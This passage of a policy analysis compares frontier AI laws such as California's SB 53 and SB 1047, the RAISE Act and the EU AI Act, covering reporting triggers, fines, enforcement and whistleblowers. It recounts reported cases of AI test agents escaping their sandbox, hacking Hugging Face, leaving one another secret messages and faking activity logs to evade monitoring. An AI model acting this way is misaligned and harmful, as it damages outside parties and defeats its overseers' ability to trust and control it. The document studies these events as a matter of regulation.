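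Some evidence will come earlier. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September 2027, and rules on overlaps with product-safety law by 2 August. If it misses those dates, or if several countries still have no working authority by the summer, companies will have the same reasons to ask for more time as they had in 2025.

The other test is whether the Commission ever imposes a fine under the act. It has five years from a violation to do so, and an investigation can extend that period, so the lack of a fine in 2027 would prove little. The Commission could also close a case by making a developer's promises legally binding, which might change the developer's conduct more than a fine would. But if it drops the OpenAI and Anthropic cases without a fine, binding promises or a published explanation, other developers will have little reason to fear its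 powers.

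## Whether narrower triggers and smaller fines matter

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, making California the first state where a frontier AI law can be observed in practice. Two events in its first year tested parts of the law that legislators had narrowed before their final vote. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, which SB 53 prohibits. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and state officials concluded that the company did not have to report it.

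Defenders of the cuts can reply that OpenAI made the hack public anyway, and that a $10 million fine would matter little more than a $1 million one to a company of its size. The first point depends on the wording of the law, and the second on arithmetic.

### What developers must report

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares the draft of 8 July 2025, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, with the final text on AGORA. Legislators made all these changes before the final vote.

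| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights | Always reportable | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Reportable | Reportable, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or injury |
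| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable, except in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Same exception, and the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

An amendment of 5 September 2025 made physical harm a condition for reporting stolen or altered weights, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Legislators could instead have required a report only when the access raised the risk of serious harm, as SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act did. That would have fixed the old wording, which was arguably too broad because an engineer who opened a file without permission could have set off a report to the state. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the California bill, told the outlet that theft is dangerous before anyone is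 hurt because somebody who fully controls a stolen model can retrain it until its safeguards are gone.

The exception for evaluations has a sensible purpose. Developers run tests that tempt a model to deceive them so they can find the problem before release. If they had to report every time a model deceived them in such a test, they could avoid reports by testing less. The exception was already in the July draft, and it applies only to deception. A developer that lost control of a model during a test would still have to report it if somebody was injured.

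Several accounts of the law get this wrong. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not testing whether they would deceive the company. Legislative staff made the opposite mistake. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the hack, listed incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage but left out deception.

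### Whether the Hugging Face hack met the threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told that hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every hack involving an AI company.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so Snow was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident. The fourth, deception, is a closer question. Mission Local reports that an outside investigation, published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because the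 test was not designed to elicit that behavior.

The state's best argument rests on a condition legislators added in September 2025, which requires the deception to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law counts an unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control as ways a catastrophe can happen, and OpenAI's models did both. But the models were looking for the answers to a test, and a reasonable official could decide either way on whether their actions materially raised the chance of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

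Under the July 2025 draft, the answer would have been much easier. OpenAI lost control of its models, and they damaged another company, which had to investigate and repair its systems. OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that repair costs are not "damage to rights in money or property", but the deception clause would probably have covered the case too, because it did not yet require an added risk of catastrophe.

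The September amendment probably decided whether OpenAI had to report, but it made less difference to what the state learned about this hack. The models attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI published its own account on 21 July, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for reports.

An earlier incident is better evidence that the trigger matters. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, Mission Local reported, and OpenAI had not disclosed it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it noticed irregular activity that month. If it knew of the hijacking then, a duty to report property damage would have required it to alert California weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials might have done nothing, but they could have asked questions.

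KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no similar rule required OpenAI to disclose that its models had done the hacking. Anthropic's disclosures were also voluntary. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had searched 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which its models had got into real organizations' systems, according to the CalMatters transcript. SB 53 did not require the search, so a less careful company could have skipped it.

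The business groups that opposed SB 53 told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in 2025 that a developer may not know all the facts by the 15-day reporting deadline. That is probably true of most serious incidents, but the law requires only the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and a developer can amend the report later.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Researchers had the same problem with New York City's hiring law, because they could not tell an employer with nothing to post from one breaking the rules. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized figures each year on the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report lists none, readers will learn only that nobody reported an incident in a year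 when several companies admitted that their models had hacked outsiders.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack because it had several ways to trigger a report. The text that the California Legislature passed defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. Two of them fit this case: a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

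SB 1047's definition of an incident had no exception for evaluations and did not require anyone to be hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours.

Wiener is probably right, though SB 1047's wording is open to some argument. The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or similarly serious harm. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into a site that hosts AI models did not demonstrably raise the risk of such harm. SB 53 has a similar condition, but only for deception. Under SB 1047, OpenAI's containment failure would have been enough, whether or not the models deceived anyone. It is also easier to argue that failing to contain models with strong hacking skills raises the risk of a serious attack.

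The bill might not have prevented the hack. Its ban on using or releasing dangerous models did not apply to use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. Other duties did apply, including safety requirements before training and a duty to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks. The attorney general could have asked for a large fine, damages and a court order if he had proved that OpenAI neglected one of these duties and that the neglect led to the hack, but an escape alone does not show a lack of care.

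Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied to Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law.

### OpenAI's request to widen the law

Hugging Face, the company that had been hacked, was the first to call for an update. Its chief executive asked on 3 August for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web. OpenAI asked on 21 August that SB 53 cover models still in training or testing.

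OpenAI's wording would have removed the injury requirement, because it covered conduct that "could" get past another company's security and expose confidential information. It was narrower than SB 1047 in other ways. A model that escaped its test environment but attacked nobody else might not have counted. OpenAI also asked mainly for a duty to monitor models, and the state learns nothing from monitoring unless the developer must also report what it finds.

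Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a maker of AI control systems, said such costs could form a "moat" around established developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage teams often cannot absorb the cost of compliance. But if legislators applied the new duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as they did with most of SB 53, startups would not have to pay for them.

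The legislature ended its session without changing SB 53's definition. On 31 August it approved a separate bill, SB 813, to set up independent safety assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The definition was still unchanged in December, when Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to widen it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

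A developer can also violate SB 53 without any incident if it fails to follow its own safety framework. The first public accusation of this kind came five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

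OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model, and its tests had not found such autonomy. But OpenAI had said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the framework and said it "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

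The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

SB 53 excuses false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such excuse for breaking a framework. If the case reached a judge, a sincere mistake by OpenAI would still break the law, though it would probably lower the fine, because the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

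A company can easily avoid this kind of dispute by changing its framework first, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes and explains the change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because OpenAI had to follow only a plan that it had written and could change.

The September cuts raised the fine OpenAI could face for unknowingly breaking its framework, because they replaced the small fines for unknowing violations with a single maximum of $1 million.

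### What the maximum fines amount to

Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year, and has spent $500 million on the computing to train its newest model. It takes in about $76,000 a minute, or $1 million in about 13 minutes. The table shows the largest fine it could face for a first violation.

| Law | Formula | Largest first fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
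| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10 percent of the model's training-compute cost, then 30 percent; only if the violation caused harm, theft or an imminent threat to the public | $50 million | 11 hours |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act as passed | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act as amended after passage | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | 13 minutes |
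| Illinois SB 315 | Civil fines on nearly the same model as California and New York, according to MultiState | Similar to theirs | Similar to theirs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

The formulas matter as much as the amounts. SB 1047's fine would have grown with the cost of training and the EU's grows with revenue, so both formulas keep pace with the industry. SB 53's maximum is a fixed sum, so it matters less as a company grows. If this company doubled its revenue, the maximum would equal less than seven minutes of sales.

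The San Francisco Public Press divided $1 million by the 50 casualties in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe and got $20,000 per life. This is misleading because the law fines companies for failing to publish or report something, making false statements, or breaking their own frameworks, not for causing deaths. A company that followed its framework and still caused a disaster would owe nothing under SB 53. But the law leaves other remedies in place, so the victims' families could still sue for damages, which would probably cost the company far more than $1 million.

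### How likely a company is to pay

A company tempted to break a rule can compare what it would save with the expected cost of a penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the attorney general wins a $1 million fine for one violation in ten, the expected cost is $100,000, the same as for a $10 million fine won for one violation in a hundred. A state could therefore make up for a tenfold cut in its fines by penalizing ten times as many violators.

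This works only up to a point, because the chance of a penalty can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose the safeguards in a company's framework would delay a new model by one day, and the model will add 1 percent to the company's revenue. For the company in the table, the delay would cost about $1.1 million in sales. Even if the state caught every violation and always won the maximum fine of $1 million, the fine would be slightly less than the lost sales.

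A $10 million fine would deter the company if it saw at least an 11 percent chance of paying. The threshold is about 2 percent for SB 1047's $50 million fine and less than 0.1 percent for the EU's maximum. These figures make all the laws look stronger than they are, since authorities rarely impose the maximum for a first violation. They also leave out that executives may follow a law because it is the law, which surely explains much of what companies do.

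A company's chance of paying a fine depends partly on whether the state learns of the violation. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it does, a 50 percent chance that the attorney general then sues, and a 50 percent chance that the suit succeeds. The company then has a 5 percent chance of paying, so a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000. If wider reporting duties doubled the chance of discovery to 40 percent, the expected cost would double to $100,000 with the same fine. The effects of a narrower trigger and a lower maximum fine therefore multiply, and halving both the chance of discovery and the fine would cut the expected cost to a quarter.

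### How a small fine could still deter

The maximum fine in SB 53 applies to each violation, but the law does not say how to count violations, so the first judge who hears a case will have to decide. In a single release, a company might skip a safeguard its framework required, tell the public it had complied, and publish an incomplete report, which could bring $3 million in fines. If a judge counted every day as a new violation, a company that ignored its framework for 90 days could owe $90 million. That is still less than a day's revenue for the company in the table, but it would exceed many of the savings from breaking the rule. Colorado counts a separate violation for each consumer, and the federal FRONTIER Act would count each day as one.

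Court orders could do more than fines. An order keeping the new model off the market for a month would cost the same company about $33 million in sales. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for such an order, while SB 53's penalty section lets him seek only a fine. SB 53 lets a safety employee who suffers retaliation ask a court for an immediate order against the company, so legislators were willing to use court orders in at least one part of the bill.

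A company may also fear for its reputation. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that studies extreme risks from technology, told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message. A state lawsuit over a dangerous model would worry customers and investors much more than the fine would, and it could also encourage private lawsuits.

But the public must know about a violation before it can hurt a company's reputation. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because OpenAI's framework and safety report were public. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's annual summary will not name companies, so a developer that reports a serious incident may suffer no public embarrassment. This confidentiality gives companies a good reason to report honestly, but it also means that those that don't have little reason to worry about their reputations.

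Concern for their reputations also did not stop companies from weakening their promises. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute index that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development when a model approached certain dangers. SB 53 allows companies to make such changes.

For this reason, larger fines might not improve compliance with safety frameworks. If breaking a framework cost $100 million instead of $1 million, a company's lawyers would have a stronger reason to write one that is hard to break. OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex already relies on ambiguity in its own framework. Higher fines would work better for the duty to report incidents, because the legislature defined that duty and companies can't rewrite it. But OpenAI would still have owed nothing for staying silent about Hugging Face if, as the state concluded,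 it had no duty to report.

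## Whether an attorney general can enforce alone

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 a second time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue OpenAI for the fine, and the attorneys general of New York, Illinois and Colorado have the same control over the fines in their states' laws.

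The versions that California, New York and Colorado replaced had also let only the attorney general seek fines, so no late amendment there took away a general right to sue. People who want private suits are therefore objecting to how the bills were drafted.

### How the exclusive design works

An outsider who suspects a violation can complain to the attorney general, who decides whether to investigate, demand documents and sue. If the office does nothing, the outsider cannot appeal, because none of the four laws requires an attorney general to act. In May 2026, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras and to compel OpenAI to produce documents on possible conflicts of interest, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). That request did not concern SB 53, but the office is equally free to ignore a complaint about a missing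 safety report.

The arrangement differs slightly in the other states. New York's DIGIT office can charge a company for failing to register, but it cannot seek the large fines. Colorado's attorney general must usually offer a company time to fix a violation before taking enforcement action.

SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so people harmed in a disaster could still sue under those. SB 53 shuts out people who can show that a company broke the rules but not that the violation hurt them, which is the situation with most violations of a transparency law.

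### The case for a single enforcer

These laws are new, and no judge has decided, for example, how to count violations under SB 53 or how general a safety framework can be before it fails to meet the law's requirements. If dozens of plaintiffs raised these questions at once, courts could give conflicting answers, and a company might not know which to follow. An attorney general can choose a strong first case and publish guidance before bringing it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued two advisories in 2025 on how existing law applies to companies that develop, sell or use AI, according to his office.

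Private suits can also make innocent companies pay. Suppose a company would spend $2 million defending a case and has a 10 percent chance of losing $5 million. Settling for anything under $2.5 million saves it money on average, even though it would probably win at trial. Lawyers can therefore profit from weak cases. An attorney general has less reason to bring them, since the office does not depend on settlements for its income.

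A third consideration is specific to frontier AI. Developers send the state confidential reports on serious incidents, and they would probably be less candid if they expected plaintiffs' lawyers to demand copies in a lawsuit.

An attorney general can more easily enforce a law alone when it covers few companies. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above California's threshold, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, where Charlie Bullock works. More developers have surely crossed it since, but a small team can still watch all of them. Colorado's law covers far more organizations, so the argument for a single enforcer is much weaker there.

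### The case against

Critics of leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone point to small staffs, politics and the lack of any duty to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. A private right of action would not create systematic checks, but it would give more people a reason to look for violations.

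An office's priorities can also change when a new attorney general takes over. A privacy advocate in PogoWasRight's *There’s another sheriff in town* recalled that Connecticut was very active on data breaches under Attorney General Richard Blumenthal and seemed to bring fewer cases after he left for the US Senate. This is one observer's impression, but such a shift is plausible, and none of the four AI laws guards against it.

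In April 2026, Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking a judge to pause enforcement of the state's first AI act. His decision was reasonable, since he had a lawsuit to defend and the legislature was about to rewrite the law. But because nobody else could enforce the act, his agreement was enough to stop all enforcement.

### What private suits did in Illinois

Illinois has tested the alternative, private lawsuits, for longer than any other state, though under a privacy law rather than an AI safety law. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation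 itself.

Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, so the two states can be roughly compared.

| Case | Who sued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, face recognition in photos (Illinois) | Users | $650 million settlement, approved in 2021 |
| BNSF Railway, truck drivers' fingerprints (Illinois) | Drivers | $228 million judgment in 2022; settled for $75 million after the judge threw out the damages |
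| White Castle, employees' fingerprints (Illinois) | Employees | Company estimated it could owe $17 billion; settled for about $9.4 million |
| Meta, face recognition in photos (Texas) | Attorney general | $1.4 billion settlement, 2024 |

Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015. Texas sued its parent, Meta, in 2022, in the first case the state had brought under its thirteen-year-old law. By then Meta had already announced that it was shutting the feature down, so the private plaintiffs probably did more to change its conduct. The Texas settlement was more than twice as large, but so was the state's population, and both settlements came to roughly $50 per resident. More than a million Illinois users received about $400 each, while the Texas money went to the state.

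The White Castle case shows a risk of letting individuals sue. Employees scanned a finger to use the company's computers, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. The company estimated that damages could reach $17 billion for up to 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each, though there was no suggestion that anyone had stolen a fingerprint. The court said that damages were discretionary and asked legislators to look at the problem.

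In August 2024 Governor JB Pritzker signed an amendment that treats repeated scans of the same person by the same method as a single violation. At $1,000 each, 9,500 workers could recover $9.5 million for the collection of their fingerprints, close to what White Castle paid. The amendment, which came sixteen years after the law passed, weakened it in the sense that it reduces what violators owe. But it kept the private right of action and removed its least defensible result, damages that multiplied with each scan.

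Frontier AI laws would need a different kind of private right of action than biometric privacy laws. Someone whose face a company scans has an obvious claim, but no particular person is the victim when a company fails to publish a safety framework. If legislators let any Californian collect $1,000 for that failure, they would recreate the White Castle problem on a larger scale. They could instead let outside groups sue for an order requiring the company to publish its framework, but not for damages. A group like the Midas Project would then have a remedy, and lawyers would have little to gain from mass claims.

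### Two chatbot bills in California

California legislators have been willing to let people sue over AI. SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Companies must have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that they are talking to a machine. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

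Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or certain other dangers. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and children who suffered damages could also have sued. Newsom objected that the bill might in practice ban minors from using the products.

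Both bills let injured people sue, so the private right does not explain why AB 1064 failed. The bills differed in the duties they imposed, with SB 243 requiring warnings and procedures and AB 1064 keeping some products away from children altogether. Newsom's choice resembles what happened to frontier laws, where transparency duties survived and bans on releasing dangerous models did not. It also suggests that a modest private remedy for injured people would not have caused SB 53 to fail, although the technology lobby might have fought SB 53 harder than it fought SB 243.

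Injured people did not wait for SB 243 to sue. In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California courts over harm to teenagers and adults, including claims of wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A woman also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions and that the company had kept his account open after calling her complaint serious. Her claims include negligence, defective design and unfair competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

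### Attorneys general without an AI statute

*The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016) documents that state attorneys general used general consumer law to enforce privacy long before most states had privacy statutes. Several are now applying general consumer law to AI.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, about four months after the attack. The European Commission had still not opened formal proceedings by early December.

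The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two old laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says it misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. California's unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support the case even without a separate claim for SB 53's fine.

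The older laws let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53's penalty section does not. The unfair-competition law sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on how a judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state brought that case under general consumer law too, and the total was about 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

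But cases under these laws are harder to win. An attorney general can prove that a company missed a reporting deadline by comparing dates, while proving a public nuisance means persuading a judge that the company unreasonably interfered with a right the whole community shares. Judges disagree about how broadly to apply that standard. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

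SB 53's narrow definition also left Bonta to find out much of what happened himself. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had to report those events only if somebody was hurt or one of the law's other conditions applied. Bonta also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He has accused it of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on any of this yet.

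Bonta had leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over most developers because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. AP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) described him and Delaware's attorney general as having "unique powers" over the company, whose restructuring they spent months reviewing. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose the restructuring in exchange for safety commitments, including one that let a committee of the nonprofit halt a model's release. Google and Meta made no such agreement because they were never charities. Bonta's office later told OpenAI that the state had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

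The front page of the complaint lists eight of Bonta's lawyers, the number of people his department had expected to need for all its work under SB 53. The lawyers presumably have other cases, but a suit against one developer could easily occupy a team of that size. Bonta's office also said in 2025 that it would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

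Florida acted even earlier, although it has no frontier AI law. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. The suit makes ten claims, including four for deceptive or unfair trade practices and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and court orders, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

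Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat, so suspicion of AI companies is not limited to attorneys general of one party. Alabama's attorney general has also issued a subpoena, though the state has no frontier law. Kentucky has addressed the problem of small staffs by having a private firm run its chatbot lawsuit, one that played a lead role in the opioid cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. States often pay such firms a share of what they recover. That brings back some of the incentives that critics dislike in private suits, though an elected official still decides whether to sue and when to settle.

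All these cases followed public harm or embarrassment. They are good evidence that attorneys general will sue over a famous hack or a suicide, but they provide little evidence about whether one will sue over a vague safety framework or a late report, which are the kinds of violations the frontier laws cover.

### A private suit under the unfair-competition law

On 12 November 2026, days before Bonta filed his case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite statements by the companies' leaders about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Like Bonta, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices.

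Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the unfair-competition law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property, a requirement that does not apply to Bonta. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement for organizations in 2023, when it held that a medical association could sue Aetna because it had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. A nonprofit that had diverted staff to deal with AI risks might use the same argument. If it won, it could get a court order or the return of money, but not civil penalties.

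The remedy is a larger problem, because California judges can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set economic policy. An order halting the work of five companies would clearly do that.

A smaller case would have better prospects. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under the state's unfair-competition law over violations of a federal banking statute, although Congress had repealed that statute's own private right of action. A plaintiff who had lost money could try to use the same law to sue over a violation of SB 53 and ask a judge to order a developer to publish a missing document. If a court accepted the argument, SB 53 would have a limited form of private enforcement that its text does not mention, and the business groups that fought the bill would have a reason to ask legislators to prohibit such suits.

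### Whistleblowers

The only private right to sue that SB 53 itself creates is for employees who face retaliation. How much protection they have depends on what they report.

California's general labor law already protects people who report lawbreaking, so an employee in any job can tell officials that their company has violated SB 53, including by ignoring its published framework or misleading the public about its safety work. LawAI considers this SB 53's main success for whistleblowers, because such conduct was usually legal before SB 53 and employees who reported it had no protection.

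SB 53 protects a narrower group, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", when they warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. LawAI thinks this group could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

Contractors have neither protection. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators cut contractors, board members and corporate officers from the bill shortly before the final vote, although Newsom's expert group had recommended covering contractors. The final text covers only employees, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as protecting contractors. LawAI notes that contractors often test models for dangerous behavior, and that outside evaluators get no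 protection either, even if they help a government investigation. Someone who works full time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a judge that she counts as an employee.

If a company's agents keep escaping a test, an engineer it employs can tell the attorney general that the company is ignoring its own framework, and can sue if it fires her for doing so, but a contractor who makes the same report can lose the contract with no remedy under SB 53.

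The contractor might be better off in New York, although the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. Early versions of the bill had them, but legislators removed them before passing it in June 2025. New York's general labor law covers contractors. It also protects warnings about a substantial danger to public safety even if only one person is at risk, while SB 53's rule for such warnings covers only catastrophic risks. Potential whistleblowers therefore lost less protection when legislators removed the rules than the RAISE Act's text alone would suggest.

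It isn't clear what a California employee who sues over retaliation can win. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), relief is limited to court orders and legal fees, while LawAI expects damages to be available too, through the existing labor code. The state's labor commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, or 0.002 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. An engineer's biggest loss may be stock. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told senators in 2024 that employees risked losing all their equity in the company if they did not sign agreements not to criticize it. SB 53 does not mention such clawbacks, according to the Public Press.

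SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The company must update the employee who made a report every month and its board every quarter, so directors will find it harder to claim they never heard of a problem.

Whistleblowers are not a substitute for a private right of action. An employee who wins a retaliation case gets a remedy for the retaliation, but the company pays for the violation she reported only if the attorney general also sues. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if she reported a danger that breaks no law.

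### What would settle the question

From January 2027, three attorneys general will enforce similar frontier AI laws against mostly the same companies. The number and results of their cases will be the best test of exclusive enforcement, though a low number could also mean that companies are obeying the laws. The figures would be more useful if each office also published how many complaints it received, how many it investigated and why it closed the rest, which none of the three laws requires.

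The best evidence will come from cases in which an outsider has publicly documented a violation. If an attorney general investigates and explains the outcome, whatever it is, the case for private suits becomes much weaker. If the Midas Project's two complaints are still unanswered in 2029, it will be harder to defend leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. It will also matter whether one state sues over conduct that the other two ignored, since three independent offices offer some of the protection that private plaintiffs would.

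Whether an attorney general can enforce AI safety laws alone is unlikely to be clear soon. Texas settled with Meta 29 months after suing, and a case filed in early 2027 that moved at the same speed would end in mid-2029.

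## Whether it matters that outside audits were dropped

An attorney general who relies on complaints and press reports would find violations more easily if an outsider with access to the company checked it every year. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor each year, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 scheduled audits for 2030, but legislators removed them less than two weeks before the final vote. Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement in July 2026.

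Critics say dropping outside audits removed the only routine check on what companies say about themselves. Defenders of the change reply that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer, and that an auditor the developer pays is a weak check anyway.

### When New York's audit disappeared

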